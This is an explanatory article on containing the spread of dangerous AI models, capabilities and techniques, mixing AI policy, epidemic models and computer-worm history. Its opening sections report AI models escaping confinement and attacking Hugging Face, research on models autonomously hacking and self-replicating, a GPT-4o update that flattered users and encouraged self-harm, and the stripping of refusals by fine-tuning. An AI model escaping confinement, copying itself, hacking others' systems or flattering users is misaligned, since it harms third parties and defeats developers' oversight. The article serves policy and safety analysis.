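# Containment: stopping the spread of a dangerous AI model or capability

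## What does it mean to contain an AI model or a capability?

In AI policy, containment means stopping or slowing the spread of a harmful AI model, capability or technique by blocking the ways it travels. The idea comes from disease control, where health officials isolate sick people so that they don't infect others. In AI, what spreads may be a file, an ability that several companies can build independently, or a method short enough to fit in an email. Governments can attempt containment by law. In June 2026, for example, a United States order took two leading models offline worldwide. Developers also attempt it on their own when they decide a model is too dangerous to publish.

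Newspapers also use "containment" to mean keeping a single AI system inside the environment where its developer is testing it. *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) used the word this way after a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack, as *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts. This second problem is more clearly called confinement, and developers usually address it with a sandbox, which limits what a system under test can touch. Confinement can fail without any spread. For example, a model running on its developer's own servers may break into another company's computers and do a lot of damage, but nobody new has a copy of it. The two problems overlap only when an escaped system also copies itself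 somewhere else.

### Weights, training and access

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers. The first and longest stage, pre-training, runs through billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In fine-tuning, which comes later and costs far less, a developer trains the model further on a small selection of data, for example to make it better at reading X-rays or to make it refuse dangerous requests. Inference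 means running the finished model, which happens every time someone asks it a question and needs much less hardware than training.

A model's weights hold the result of its expensive training. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model without paying to train it, and can even fine-tune it to remove the refusals that the developer put in.

An external hard drive from an ordinary shop can hold the weights of a very large model. Kimi K2, published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has one trillion parameters (in practice, weights), and *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), gives its download size as 958.52 gigabytes. Kimi K3 followed a year later with 2.8 trillion parameters. It was the largest open model in the world at its release, according to The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* (2026), and Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*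 (2026) gives its size as 1.56 terabytes. The file grew by about 63 percent while the parameter count nearly tripled, because K3 uses little more than half a byte per parameter and K2 used almost a whole byte.

Developers let other people use their models mainly through hosted access or by publishing the weights. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers use the model through an app or through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. The developer can change, restrict or withdraw a hosted model, as Hadley (2026) explains in *Guardrails Under Test*, and can see who is using it and for what. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer can do none of these things with the downloaded copies. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term is imprecise because most developers who publish weights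 don't publish the training data or training code.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

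A developer can move from hosted access to open weights at any time but can never move back, which is why *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release "one-directional". The French company Mistral made this move within a month. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a hosted preview of the company's new trillion-parameter model on 6 October 2026, and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 29 October that the weights were on Hugging Face. Until it released the weights, Mistral could still have chosen to keep the model hosted.

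Open release is also a common business practice. More than half of the foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many products) commercially available in 2025 were open-weight, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*. Tse and colleagues write that open-weight models let outside researchers check a developer's claims, let hospitals and firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let speakers of small languages adapt a model that no large company would adapt for them. A rule against open release takes these benefits away from people who mean no harm.

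### A model, a capability and a technique

Keeping a model's weights secret stops that model from spreading, but does much less to stop its capabilities from spreading. A capability, such as finding flaws in software, can appear in a second model whose developer never saw the first model's weights. Open models can catch up with closed ones without anyone publishing the closed weights, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that they reach the level of the best closed models about four months later on average.

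A technique spreads even more easily, because it is a method, such as a way of training a model to reason step by step, and fits in a research paper. A new technique can also change what an old model can do. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *We have no plan for preventing loss of control* gives the example of Llama-3-405B, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024. In February 2025, researchers published s1, a dataset of about 1,000 worked examples of reasoning. The commenter argues that cheap fine-tuning on those examples could now turn the old Llama into a reasoning model, which wasn't possible when it was released. The commenter doesn't report testing this on Llama-3-405B, but the general claim has better support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes researchers fine-tuning highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. If the commenter is right, a safety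 test on release day measures only what people know how to get out of a model at that time. The commenter would judge open weights by the computing power used to train them and by how well they predict text, which later techniques don't change.

Safety research produces some techniques that could be misused. To find out whether a model has a dangerous ability, testers have to elicit it, and anyone else who has the model can then use the same method. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an agenda by scientists from several countries, warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share".

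### The five channels

A channel is a route by which a model, capability or technique reaches new holders. There are five.

| Channel | What moves | What could block it | Can anyone undo the spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | The weights | A decision or a law against publishing them; a period of hosted access first | No. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but other people's downloads remain |
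| Theft or leak | The weights | Security around the file and checks on the staff who handle it | Only by finding the thief before the file moves on |
| Distillation | Part of the capability, carried in the model's outputs | Limits on who may use the hosted model and how heavily; detection of bulk copying | No. The developer can close the account, but the copyist keeps the new model |
| Rediscovery, with help from published research | The technique, and later the capability | Secrecy about methods; limits on research or on its publication | No |
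| Self-copying by an autonomous system | The weights and the software that runs them | Confinement, and good security on the machines it might reach | Only by finding and disabling every copy |

The evidence for these channels is uneven. Deliberate release happens publicly every month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed, publicly documented case of theft as of December 2025, but it says that AI companies' data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened, because an intelligence service that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret.

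Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the same abilities. It needs a teacher that is already capable, so it cannot advance the frontier by itself, but it can copy abilities from a hosted model even if the weights have never leaked. Rediscovery happens when a second team develops the same capability independently, by reading the literature or having the same idea, without any contact with the original.

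Self-copying is the newest of the five. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an AI agent (a system that acts on its own towards a goal) setting up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues demonstrated it on deliberately vulnerable test machines and noted that no single point of control can contain such an agent.

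Some of the blocks in the table don't exist yet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades many measures by technical readiness. Controlled access for selected users and limits on open release get the top grade, which means they face no technical hurdles. Security for weights and for secret methods gets the middle grade, which means it needs significant effort. Models that run only on particular hardware and models that resist fine-tuning would both be less useful if leaked, but they get the lowest grade because neither idea has a working prototype.

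Blocking one channel leaves the others open, and a little arithmetic gives a sense of what that is worth. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, treats each channel as having a constant rate at which it delivers an adequate substitute for the withheld model. If the channels are independent, the rates add up:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ, and the average wait is 1/λ.

Suppose a well-funded group's expected rate of acquiring a capability is 0.5 a year through distillation, 0.3 through its own research and 0.2 through theft. The total is 1, so the group waits one year on average. Perfect security against theft would lower the total to 0.8 and lengthen the average wait to fifteen months. Ending distillation instead would lengthen it to two years. A real group that lost one channel would probably put more effort into the others, so this calculation overstates the delay from closing a channel.

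### Halting, delaying and limiting reach

People who argue about containment often have different aims in mind: stopping the spread permanently, delaying it, or limiting how many people the model or capability reaches. A restriction that fails at the first aim can still do well at the other two.

Halting the spread is the most demanding goal, because every channel has to stay shut to everyone indefinitely. The usual precedent is nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nonproliferation was enormously costly but somewhat enforceable, because a bomb depends on enriched uranium. That makes uranium a chokepoint, a place that much of the traffic must pass through, so blocking it has a large effect. Copying a model file doesn't depend on any comparable material. Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to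 be able to call a halt, instead treat the advanced chips that AI needs as the chokepoint, since they come from a few dozen highly specialised factories. They still consider limits on access to the models themselves essential to most plans, because wide proliferation could make control impossible.

Others think it is too late to halt the spread, or is becoming so. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argued that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control impedes good uses along with bad ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable and calls for more resilience to their risks.

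Delay is a more modest aim. It gives defenders a head start between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, during which software companies can repair flaws and health agencies can stock up on medicines. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner recommends making the most of this time, which she considers more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop proliferation. She calls it an "adaptation buffer", which the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Helen Toner* describe as a window for building resilience against misuse. The head start helps only if defenders use it. In Commey's model, giving selected defenders early access creates an exclusive advantage only if they finish deploying their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

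Withholding a model also delays some people more than others. It holds up only those who have no other route to the same capability, and a spy agency has more routes than the volunteers who maintain a piece of free software. Commey's baseline assumes that sophisticated attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and scattered defenders after 1.43, though nobody has measured the real values. Under these assumptions, about 85 percent of the attackers would have a substitute after two years of restriction, compared with 75 percent of the defenders.

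Commey's model also shows why reach deserves separate treatment. Its third group consists of opportunists, who would misuse a powerful AI model if it were free to download but would never steal or build one. After two years, the restriction still keeps the capability from nearly all of the opportunists, but from only about 15 percent of the sophisticated attackers. Cruder measures can also work on opportunists. Copies of a model survive elsewhere after a hosting site deletes it, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the deletion as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Such barriers are more useful against fraud and harassment, which grow with the number of people who try them, than against an attack on a power grid, for which one competent group may be enough.

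## When does cutting transmission stop a spread, and when does it only slow it?

Governments tried to cut the transmission of disease for centuries before anyone knew what caused it. Venice opened a plague hospital on an island in its lagoon in 1423 and a second island station in 1468, where arriving crews and cargoes waited until they seemed safe. They usually waited forty days, *quaranta giorni*, which gave quarantine its name. In 1720 a ship from the eastern Mediterranean brought plague to Marseille. Troops sealed off the city, and the next year labourers built a stone wall across part of Provence. The plague killed roughly half of Marseille's people and spread past the soldiers to other towns in the region, but it never reached Paris, and it died out in 1722.

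A century later, in 1821, France stationed troops along the Pyrenees to keep out the yellow fever that was killing thousands of people in Barcelona. Yellow fever did not take hold in France, but the troops may have had little to do with that. Nobody knew at the time that mosquitoes carry the disease.

We don't know what would have happened in 1821 without the soldiers, so we can't tell from history alone how well these cordons worked. The mathematics of epidemics is more useful here, because we can use it to calculate what share of transmission a measure must stop for a spread to die out, and how long a weaker measure would delay it.

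### The control threshold

The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues (2015), in *Epidemic processes in complex networks*, derive it from two rates. If each infectious person infects β others a day and recovers at a rate of μ a day, the infectious period lasts 1/μ days on average and R₀ = β/μ. Early in an outbreak, the number of cases after t days is proportional to e^((β − μ)t), so it grows if R₀ is above one and shrinks if R₀ is below one.

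Now suppose that a measure blocks a share p of all transmission. Each case infects (1 − p)R₀ others, and the spread dies out if that number is below one:

(1 − p)R₀ < 1, which means p > 1 − 1/R₀.

To stop a spread, a measure has to block more than half of transmission if R₀ is 2, more than two thirds if it is 3, and more than nine tenths if it is 10. It doesn't have to prevent every infection, because chains of infection die out once each case causes fewer than one new case on average. If each case causes 0.5 new ones, a single imported case leads on average to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 cases in total.

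A measure that blocks too little transmission to stop a spread can still slow it and reduce the total number of infections. For example, if a disease has an R₀ of 3 and an infectious period of four days, cases double every 1.4 days at first. With 60 percent of transmission blocked, each case still infects 1.2 others, so the disease keeps spreading, but cases double only every 14 days. If recovery brings lasting immunity, about 31 percent of the population eventually catches the disease, compared with 94 percent without the measure.

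Pastor-Satorras and colleagues point out that luck also matters when there are few cases. The first patient may recover before infecting anyone. In this simple model, a chain that starts from one case dies out by chance with probability 1/R₀, which is one half for an R₀ of 2. With ten separate cases, all ten chains have to die out, and the probability falls below one in a thousand. This is one reason health officials try so hard to act on the first few cases.

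### How much spreads before anyone notices

Officials can isolate only the patients they know about. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, therefore added a second number to R₀. They write θ for the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear, or that comes from people who never develop any. If officials isolate a share ε of patients as soon as they fall ill, they block ε(1 − θ) of all transmission. Putting this into the threshold gives

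R₀(1 − ε + εθ) < 1.

If isolation is perfect, ε equals one and the condition becomes θ < 1/R₀. Isolation alone can therefore work only if the average patient infects fewer than one person before falling ill. Better hospitals or policing can't change that limit, because it comes from the biology of the disease.

Fraser and colleagues used published studies to estimate both numbers for four viruses. The fourth column of the table shows the product of the two numbers' highest estimates, which is the most people that one patient might infect before showing symptoms.

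| Virus | R₀ | θ | Largest R₀ × θ | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | 2 to 4 in Hong Kong | Under 11% | 0.4 | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | Up to 20% | 2 | Isolation with contact tracing is enough |
| Pandemic influenza | Under 21 | 30 to 50% | 10 | Very hard to control even with both |
| HIV | 1 to about 5 | Over 80% | 5 | Both would have done little early on |

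SARS and HIV may have had a similar R₀, yet the world contained SARS within months and never contained HIV. SARS patients became most infectious days after they fell ill, which left time to isolate them. People with HIV can infect others for years before they develop AIDS.

These are best cases because the model assumes that people are isolated as soon as they have symptoms. In Hong Kong, patients still waited two days or more before going into hospital, and any such delay adds to θ. Contact tracing can recover some of that time by finding people before they fall ill. In the model, it cuts transmission by up to a further factor of four, provided isolation is already more than 90 percent effective.

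Too much COVID-19 transmission happened before symptoms for isolating the sick to stop the spread. *Bidirectional contact tracing could dramatically improve COVID-19 control* used 48 percent as its central value for this share. At that level, even perfect isolation of the sick would have worked only with an R₀ below about 2.1, and this limit ignores transmission from people who never felt ill. In one of the early models reviewed in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, isolation and tracing together stopped the virus at an R₀ above 2.5 only if less than 1 percent of transmission came before symptoms.

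### What an incomplete barrier buys

Isolation works inside an outbreak. A border closure tries to keep an outbreak somewhere else from getting in, and some infected travellers always get through. Suppose the number of cases abroad doubles every T days, and infected arrivals double with it. A barrier that stops a share r of them leaves 1 − r. Arrivals regain their old level once the outbreak abroad has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − r), which takes

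delay = T × log₂(1/(1 − r)).

Stopping half of all arrivals delays the spread by one doubling time. Stopping 90 percent delays it by 3.3 doubling times, and stopping 99 percent by 6.6. Each further tenfold cut in arrivals adds another 3.3 doubling times, though the last few travellers are usually the hardest to stop.

*Effectiveness of travel restrictions in the rapid containment of human influenza* (Mateus, Otete and colleagues, 2014) collects 23 studies that can be used to check this formula, 19 of them mathematical models. Scalia Tomba and Wallinga modelled cutting the number of imported cases by fixed percentages, and Ferguson and colleagues did the same for infected people entering Britain. *Delaying the International Spread of Pandemic Influenza* (Cooper, Pitman and colleagues, 2006) simulates cuts in air travel between the world's cities. The table gives the resulting delays in days.

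| Share stopped | Doubling times gained (formula) | Scalia Tomba and Wallinga, R₀ = 2 | Ferguson and colleagues, R₀ = 2 | Cooper and colleagues, R₀ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 11.5 | 10 | 13 |
| 99% | 6.6 | 23 | 26 | 23 |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 35 | 40 | 35 |

The formula fits well. Scalia Tomba and Wallinga's figures all imply a doubling time of about three and a half days, and the other two columns also rise in roughly equal steps. Cooper and colleagues concluded that restrictions on air travel have surprisingly little value unless almost all travel stops.

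Another simulation in the review seems to contradict this. It gives delays of 6.6 days for an 80 percent cut in air travel, 13 days for 90 percent and 133 days for 99 percent. *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*, a later review, lists 5.3, 11.7 and 131.7 days for the same cuts, each 1.3 days shorter. The longer figures almost exactly equal 1.3 days divided by the share of travel that continues (20, 10 or 1 percent). This fits the average gap between exported cases when the source produces a steady number of cases and the gap without restrictions is 1.3 days. The later review's figures appear to be the same delays with that 1.3 days subtracted.

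How long a barrier delays spread depends on whether the source is growing. Stopping 99 percent of arrivals makes the wait a hundred times longer if the source is steady, but adds only 23 days if the source keeps doubling every three and a half days. Travel restrictions therefore work much better alongside measures that bring the outbreak under control where it began. Caley, Becker and Philp (2007), in *The Waiting Time for Inter-Country Spread of Pandemic Influenza*, found that severe restrictions could delay spread by several months under favourable circumstances, if other measures also pushed the reproduction number at the source below two.

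Restricting travel delays an epidemic much less if one route stays open. In a model of Hong Kong reviewed by Mateus and colleagues, which assumed an influenza with an R₀ of 1.4, cutting air travel by 99 percent delayed the epidemic's peak by up to two weeks. Cutting only land travel or only sea travel by as much delayed it by up to one week. Cutting air and land travel together delayed it by three and a half weeks, and cutting all three delayed it by three months. The separate delays add up to only about a month, so most of the benefit came from restricting the last route.

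Timing limits the benefit further. In a model of the 2009 influenza pandemic, also in that review, a 90 percent cut in air travel delayed the spread by less than two weeks, and restrictions imposed more than six weeks after the first notification had no effect. By then the virus was already spreading within its destinations, so a few more arrivals made no difference. According to *Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (2026), border measures are useful only for a short time, before a country has detected many cases of its own. Screening travellers cannot replace restricting travel. In two models of COVID-19 in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, screening caught between 34 and 54 percent of infected passengers, which by the formula would delay the spread by about one doubling time at most.

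Delay does not always help. *Controlling Pandemic Flu* argues that travel restrictions can sometimes do harm. Mateus and colleagues explain, for example, that a delayed epidemic may arrive in the middle of the ordinary influenza season and cause a higher peak.

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations. *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings* reports the exception, an American influenza season in which international flights fell by 27 percent and deaths peaked about two weeks late. For a cut of that size, the formula predicts a delay of less than half a doubling time, or a couple of days. But the influenza peak varies in timing from year to year, so a single season is weak evidence against the models.

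### Networks with hubs

So far we have assumed that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Real contacts form a network of nodes (people, airports, computers) joined by links, and a few nodes, called hubs, have far more links than the rest. A hub with a hundred links is a hundred times as likely to catch an infection as a node with one link, and it then passes the infection to a hundred times as many others.

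Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, put this into a formula. Let λ be the rate at which an infection crosses a link, relative to the rate at which nodes recover, and let k be a node's number of links. The infection can persist only if λ is above

λc = ⟨k⟩ / ⟨k²⟩,

where the angle brackets mean an average over all nodes. Squaring k gives the hubs enormous weight. An invented example shows how much. In a network of 1,000 people, 990 have four contacts each and ten have 200. The average person has about six contacts, and if everybody had six, the threshold would be about 0.17. With the ten hubs it is 0.014, about a twelfth of that.

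An infection with a λ of 0.1 would die out in the even network but persists in the one with hubs. If a random share g of the population is immune, the effective rate is λ(1 − g), which falls below the threshold of 0.014 only when g exceeds 86 percent. Most of that protection goes to people who would hardly have spread the infection. Protecting only the ten hubs, 1 percent of the population, leaves no unprotected person with more than four contacts. This raises the threshold to at least 0.25, so the infection dies out.

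In a scale-free network the number of links per node varies so widely that ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, and λc falls towards zero. Even a very weak infection can then persist, and random protection fails unless it covers almost every node. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani compared random and targeted protection on a simulated scale-free network, in which new nodes tend to link to those that already have many links. At a spreading rate λ of 0.25, random protection had to reach almost every node to stop the infection, while protecting the best-connected nodes first stopped it at about 16 percent. That figure comes from one simulated network at one spreading rate and may not hold for others. They conclude more generally that the choice of nodes to protect matters far more than the number, and they use this to help explain why old computer viruses lingered long after antivirus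 software could remove them.

Health officials rarely have a map of who meets whom. Dezső and Barabási, in *Halting viruses in scale-free networks*, asked whether a rough guess at the hubs would do. In their model the chance of curing an infected node rises with its number of links as k^α. An α of zero means curing at random, and a higher α means a better eye for hubs. On their scale-free network, where every node has at least m links, the threshold comes out as

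λc = α × m^(α − 1).

The threshold is above zero for any positive α, so even a slight preference for curing hubs makes it possible again to wipe out the infection. Favoring hubs also took fewer cures in total, because fewer nodes were infected at any moment.

An even simpler method, which needs no data on anyone's contacts, is to pick a person at random, ask them to name an acquaintance, and protect the acquaintance. Well-connected people have more acquaintances who might name them, so this method finds them more often than chance would. In *Non massive immunization to contain spreading on complex networks*, Costa and Ferreira (2019) tried it on 42 real networks. In one of them, a network of Japanese words that occur next to each other, protecting 2.4 percent of the nodes ended the simulated infection, while breaking the network into disconnected pieces would have required removing 32 percent.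 A measure can therefore stop a harmful spread while leaving most of the network usable for other traffic.

The obvious hubs for AI weights are the large hosting platforms. The links in these network models are fixed, but when a platform removes a file, people who want it can look for another website, which may then become a hub.

### The price of starting late

Protecting hubs in advance burdens particular people or firms before anything has gone wrong. Most governments prefer to wait for an outbreak and then quarantine whoever is near it. *Rapid decay in the relative efficiency of quarantine to halt epidemics* (Strona and Castellano, 2017) compares the two approaches by how many nodes each saves. The preventive policy removes just enough well-chosen nodes beforehand to break the network into small fragments. Under the quarantine policy, every healthy neighbour of every infected node is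 removed once an outbreak has begun.

In a network of the world's air routes with 3,257 airports, quarantine fell behind prevention after the infection had passed through about three of them. Any two airports are only a few flights apart, and each has direct flights to about twelve others on average. Within a few steps, the neighbours of the infected airports include most of the network, so quarantining them all means shutting nearly everything. The American power grid has few long-distance links, so the infection spread mainly to nearby nodes and quarantine stayed competitive for longer.

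Late quarantine can be worse than doing nothing. In a random network of 100,000 nodes, with an average of five links per node and a 30 percent chance of infection per link, quarantine saved more nodes than doing nothing only if it began before 12 percent of the nodes had caught the infection and recovered. For infections too weak to cause a large outbreak, quarantine was never better than doing nothing.

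These results depend on Strona and Castellano's choice to treat a quarantined node as just as lost as an infected one. That suits a tree disease that foresters fight by felling healthy trees. But two weeks at home harm a person much less than a deadly infection does, so human quarantine stays worthwhile for longer than the model predicts. On the other hand, they assume that officials detect every infected node immediately, which makes quarantine look more effective than it would be in practice.

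### Where information differs from disease

Every threshold so far depends on recovery. An infected person is contagious for days or years and then stops, and a measure succeeds if each person infects fewer than one other on average in that time. A computer file does not recover. When the recovery rate μ is close to zero, R₀ = β/μ is enormous, and the share of transmission that must be blocked, 1 − 1/R₀, approaches 100 percent. Any blockade short of a total one therefore only slows the spread. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues describe this case as the SI model, for "susceptible" and "infected", in which nobody leaves the infected state.

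Cutting transmission may slow the spread a lot. If a measure blocks 90 percent of copying, the number of copies takes ten times as long to double. A measure that slows copying everywhere lengthens the whole process, while a barrier at a border adds a fixed delay.

Unlike a disease, a model file spreads only if someone wants it and someone else shares it. People lose interest, delete old files and move on to newer models, so active sharing can die away as an epidemic does. But any remaining copy is as usable as the first. Hoffmann, Jordan and Caramanis (2021), in *Quarantines as a Targeted Immunization Strategy*, warn that in a network with hubs a single infected traveller can restart an epidemic. That danger passes when the traveller recovers, but a file can start spreading again as long as anyone keeps a backup.

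A website also gains no immunity from having hosted a file, so it can host the file again after taking it down. Hoffmann and colleagues show that an epidemic infects the hubs early, and that the hubs shield everyone else once they recover. In one theoretical network, a total quarantine, perfectly timed to start when just under 8 percent of people had been infected, prevented any later outbreak.

A copied file also gives few of the signs that made SARS controllable. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing. In the terms used by Fraser and colleagues, θ is the share of copying that happens before anyone finds out, and for a careful thief it may be close to 100 percent. Everyone knows about an open release at once, but this doesn't help much because the downloads also begin at once.

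Rediscovery departs furthest from the disease model because it needs no contact with an earlier holder. Suppose that c new holders a year develop a capability on their own, and that each holder passes it to R others on average, with R below one. Each rediscovery then starts a chain of 1/(1 − R) holders on average, including the rediscoverer, so the total is c/(1 − R) new holders a year. With two rediscoveries a year and an R of 0.5, there are four new holders a year. Stopping all copying would cut that only to two, because the rediscoveries would continue.

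### Several channels at once

Commey's model of independent channels, whose constant yearly rates add up to a total λ (not the spreading rate in networks), also gives the odds for any given date. The probability that nothing has come through any channel after t years is e^(−λt). The median time, by which the capability has spread in half of all cases, is

ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69/λ.

Suppose a developer has a new model whose weights might leak at a rate of 0.5 a year, while rivals might reproduce its abilities at a rate of 1.0 a year. Both rates are invented to show how the channels interact.

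| Measure | Combined yearly rate | Median time to spread | Chance of spread within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.46 years | 78% |
| Halve the risk of a leak | 1.25 | 0.55 years | 71% |
| Close the leak entirely | 1.0 | 0.69 years | 63% |
| Halve the rate of rediscovery | 1.0 | 0.69 years | 63% |
| Close the leak and halve rediscovery | 0.5 | 1.39 years | 39% |

Perfect security adds less than three months to the median time before the capability spreads. Halving the rate of rediscovery, perhaps by keeping research methods secret, adds the same delay even if nothing is done about leaks. Combining perfect security with halved rediscovery triples the original median. Similarly, closing the last route into Hong Kong did more than closing any other.

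The result depends on how hard the capability is to reproduce. If rivals would rediscover it at a rate of only 0.05 a year, closing the same leak would raise the median from 1.3 years to almost 14. Preventing leaks therefore helps most when nobody else is close to matching the model. It helps less as more groups get close, because their rates of rediscovery add up, as the rates of separate channels do. Ten laboratories, each with a rate of 0.1, are together as fast as one with a rate of 1.0.

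The weakest assumption in this model is that the rates are constant. A capability that only one company can build today gets easier to build as chips become cheaper and methods become known, so rediscovery probably starts slowly and speeds up. Suppose its rate starts at zero and reaches 1.0 after six months and 2.0 after a year, while the leak stays at 0.5. Closing the leak then moves the median time to spread from 0.62 to 0.83 years, about the same gain as before. But the chance that the capability spreads in the first three months drops from 17 percent to 6 percent, compared with a drop from 31 to 22 percent under constant rates. If rediscovery speeds up this way, securing the weights removes most of the risk in the early months, when defenders have had the least time to prepare, but little of it later.

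## How well have code and knowledge been contained before?

Computer worms have tested both early action and the protection of hubs on real networks. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone opening a file or clicking a link. On 19 July 2001, a worm called Code Red began trying internet addresses at random, looking for machines that ran a Microsoft web server with a known flaw. Within fourteen hours it had infected almost 360,000 of them. Technicians protected parts of the internet by blocking the worm's traffic by hand, but it took sixteen days for most owners to repair the flaw.

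Two years later, in *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues used this outbreak to work out how good an automatic defence would have to be. They simulated two methods. Blacklisting cuts off each machine once defenders know it is infected. Content filtering blocks any message that contains the worm's code, whichever machine sends it. In an ideal network where every machine took part, blacklisting held Code Red to 1 percent of the vulnerable machines only if it reacted to each infection within 20 minutes. Content filtering did as well with a reaction time of up to two hours.

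The 20-minute limit follows from Code Red's speed. An infected machine tried ten addresses a second, and about one address in 12,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so finding a victim took 20 minutes on average. If defenders cut off every infected machine sooner than that, each one infects fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies out. Content filtering allows more time because defenders can use one captured copy to block all the others. Infections double about every 14 minutes, so one infected machine becomes roughly 400 in two hours, still only about 0.1 percent of the vulnerable machines.

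Faster worms leave much less time to start filtering. If a worm tries 100 addresses a second, filtering has to start within 18 minutes to keep infections to 10 percent. At 1,000 addresses a second, it has to start within about two minutes.

Coverage matters as much as speed. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, Code Red could still infect more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day when three quarters of all customer networks had filters at their borders. Filters at the 40 best-connected internet providers kept it below 5 percent, because most traffic passes through them. But a worm ten times as fast as Code Red still infected at least 18 percent, even when the top 100 providers reacted in under a second. Those providers covered about 99 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines, and the worm spread through the rest.

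### Worms with a weak point

Defenders have had more success when a worm depended on something they could seize. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers that lacked a patch Microsoft had released weeks earlier. Its creators were building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers that takes orders from a controller. Every day, each infected machine generated the same new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. The creators could predict the list, so they needed to register only one name on it to send new orders.

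Researchers worked out how the program generated the names, so they could take all 250 first. Every registration had to go through the domain registries, the organisations that manage endings such as .com. Support Intelligence, a security firm, began registering names at its own expense (Piscitello, 2010, *Conficker Summary and Review*). In February 2009 Microsoft, several registries and ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names worldwide, joined the effort, which became the Conficker Working Group.

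The malware's authors responded that same month with a version that generated 50,000 domain names a day across more than 100 domain endings. It could also pass updates directly between infected machines. Some national registries refused to block names without a court order, and even a day's delay could leave a gap in the blocking. Piscitello concludes that blocking at the registries does not scale. The malware's authors could lengthen the list by changing a few lines of code, and the defenders then had to deal with every added name.

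In The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), members of the working group said their biggest success was keeping Conficker's creators from controlling the botnet. They succeeded only in part, since nearly a million machines received the new version despite the blocks. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that in April 2009 some of these machines installed a fake antivirus program, for which close to a million people paid between $50 and $100. Conficker's creators later abandoned the botnet.

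Blocking the domains also did not clean the infected computers, and Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million still infected six years later. Several countries had set up national centres to help people remove malware, but the centres had no visible effect on how fast Conficker disappeared.

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped the WannaCry attack by accident when he registered a domain name. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. On 12 May 2017 it spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Hutchins noticed that it tried to contact an unregistered domain, so he bought the name, as he routinely did to track infections. New copies then stopped locking files. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), his own account, explains why. Some test environments answer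 every request for a domain, even one that doesn't exist. Hutchins believes WannaCry's creators made it shut down if it got an answer, because an answer would mean someone was studying it. Once he registered the domain, every copy that reached it shut down.

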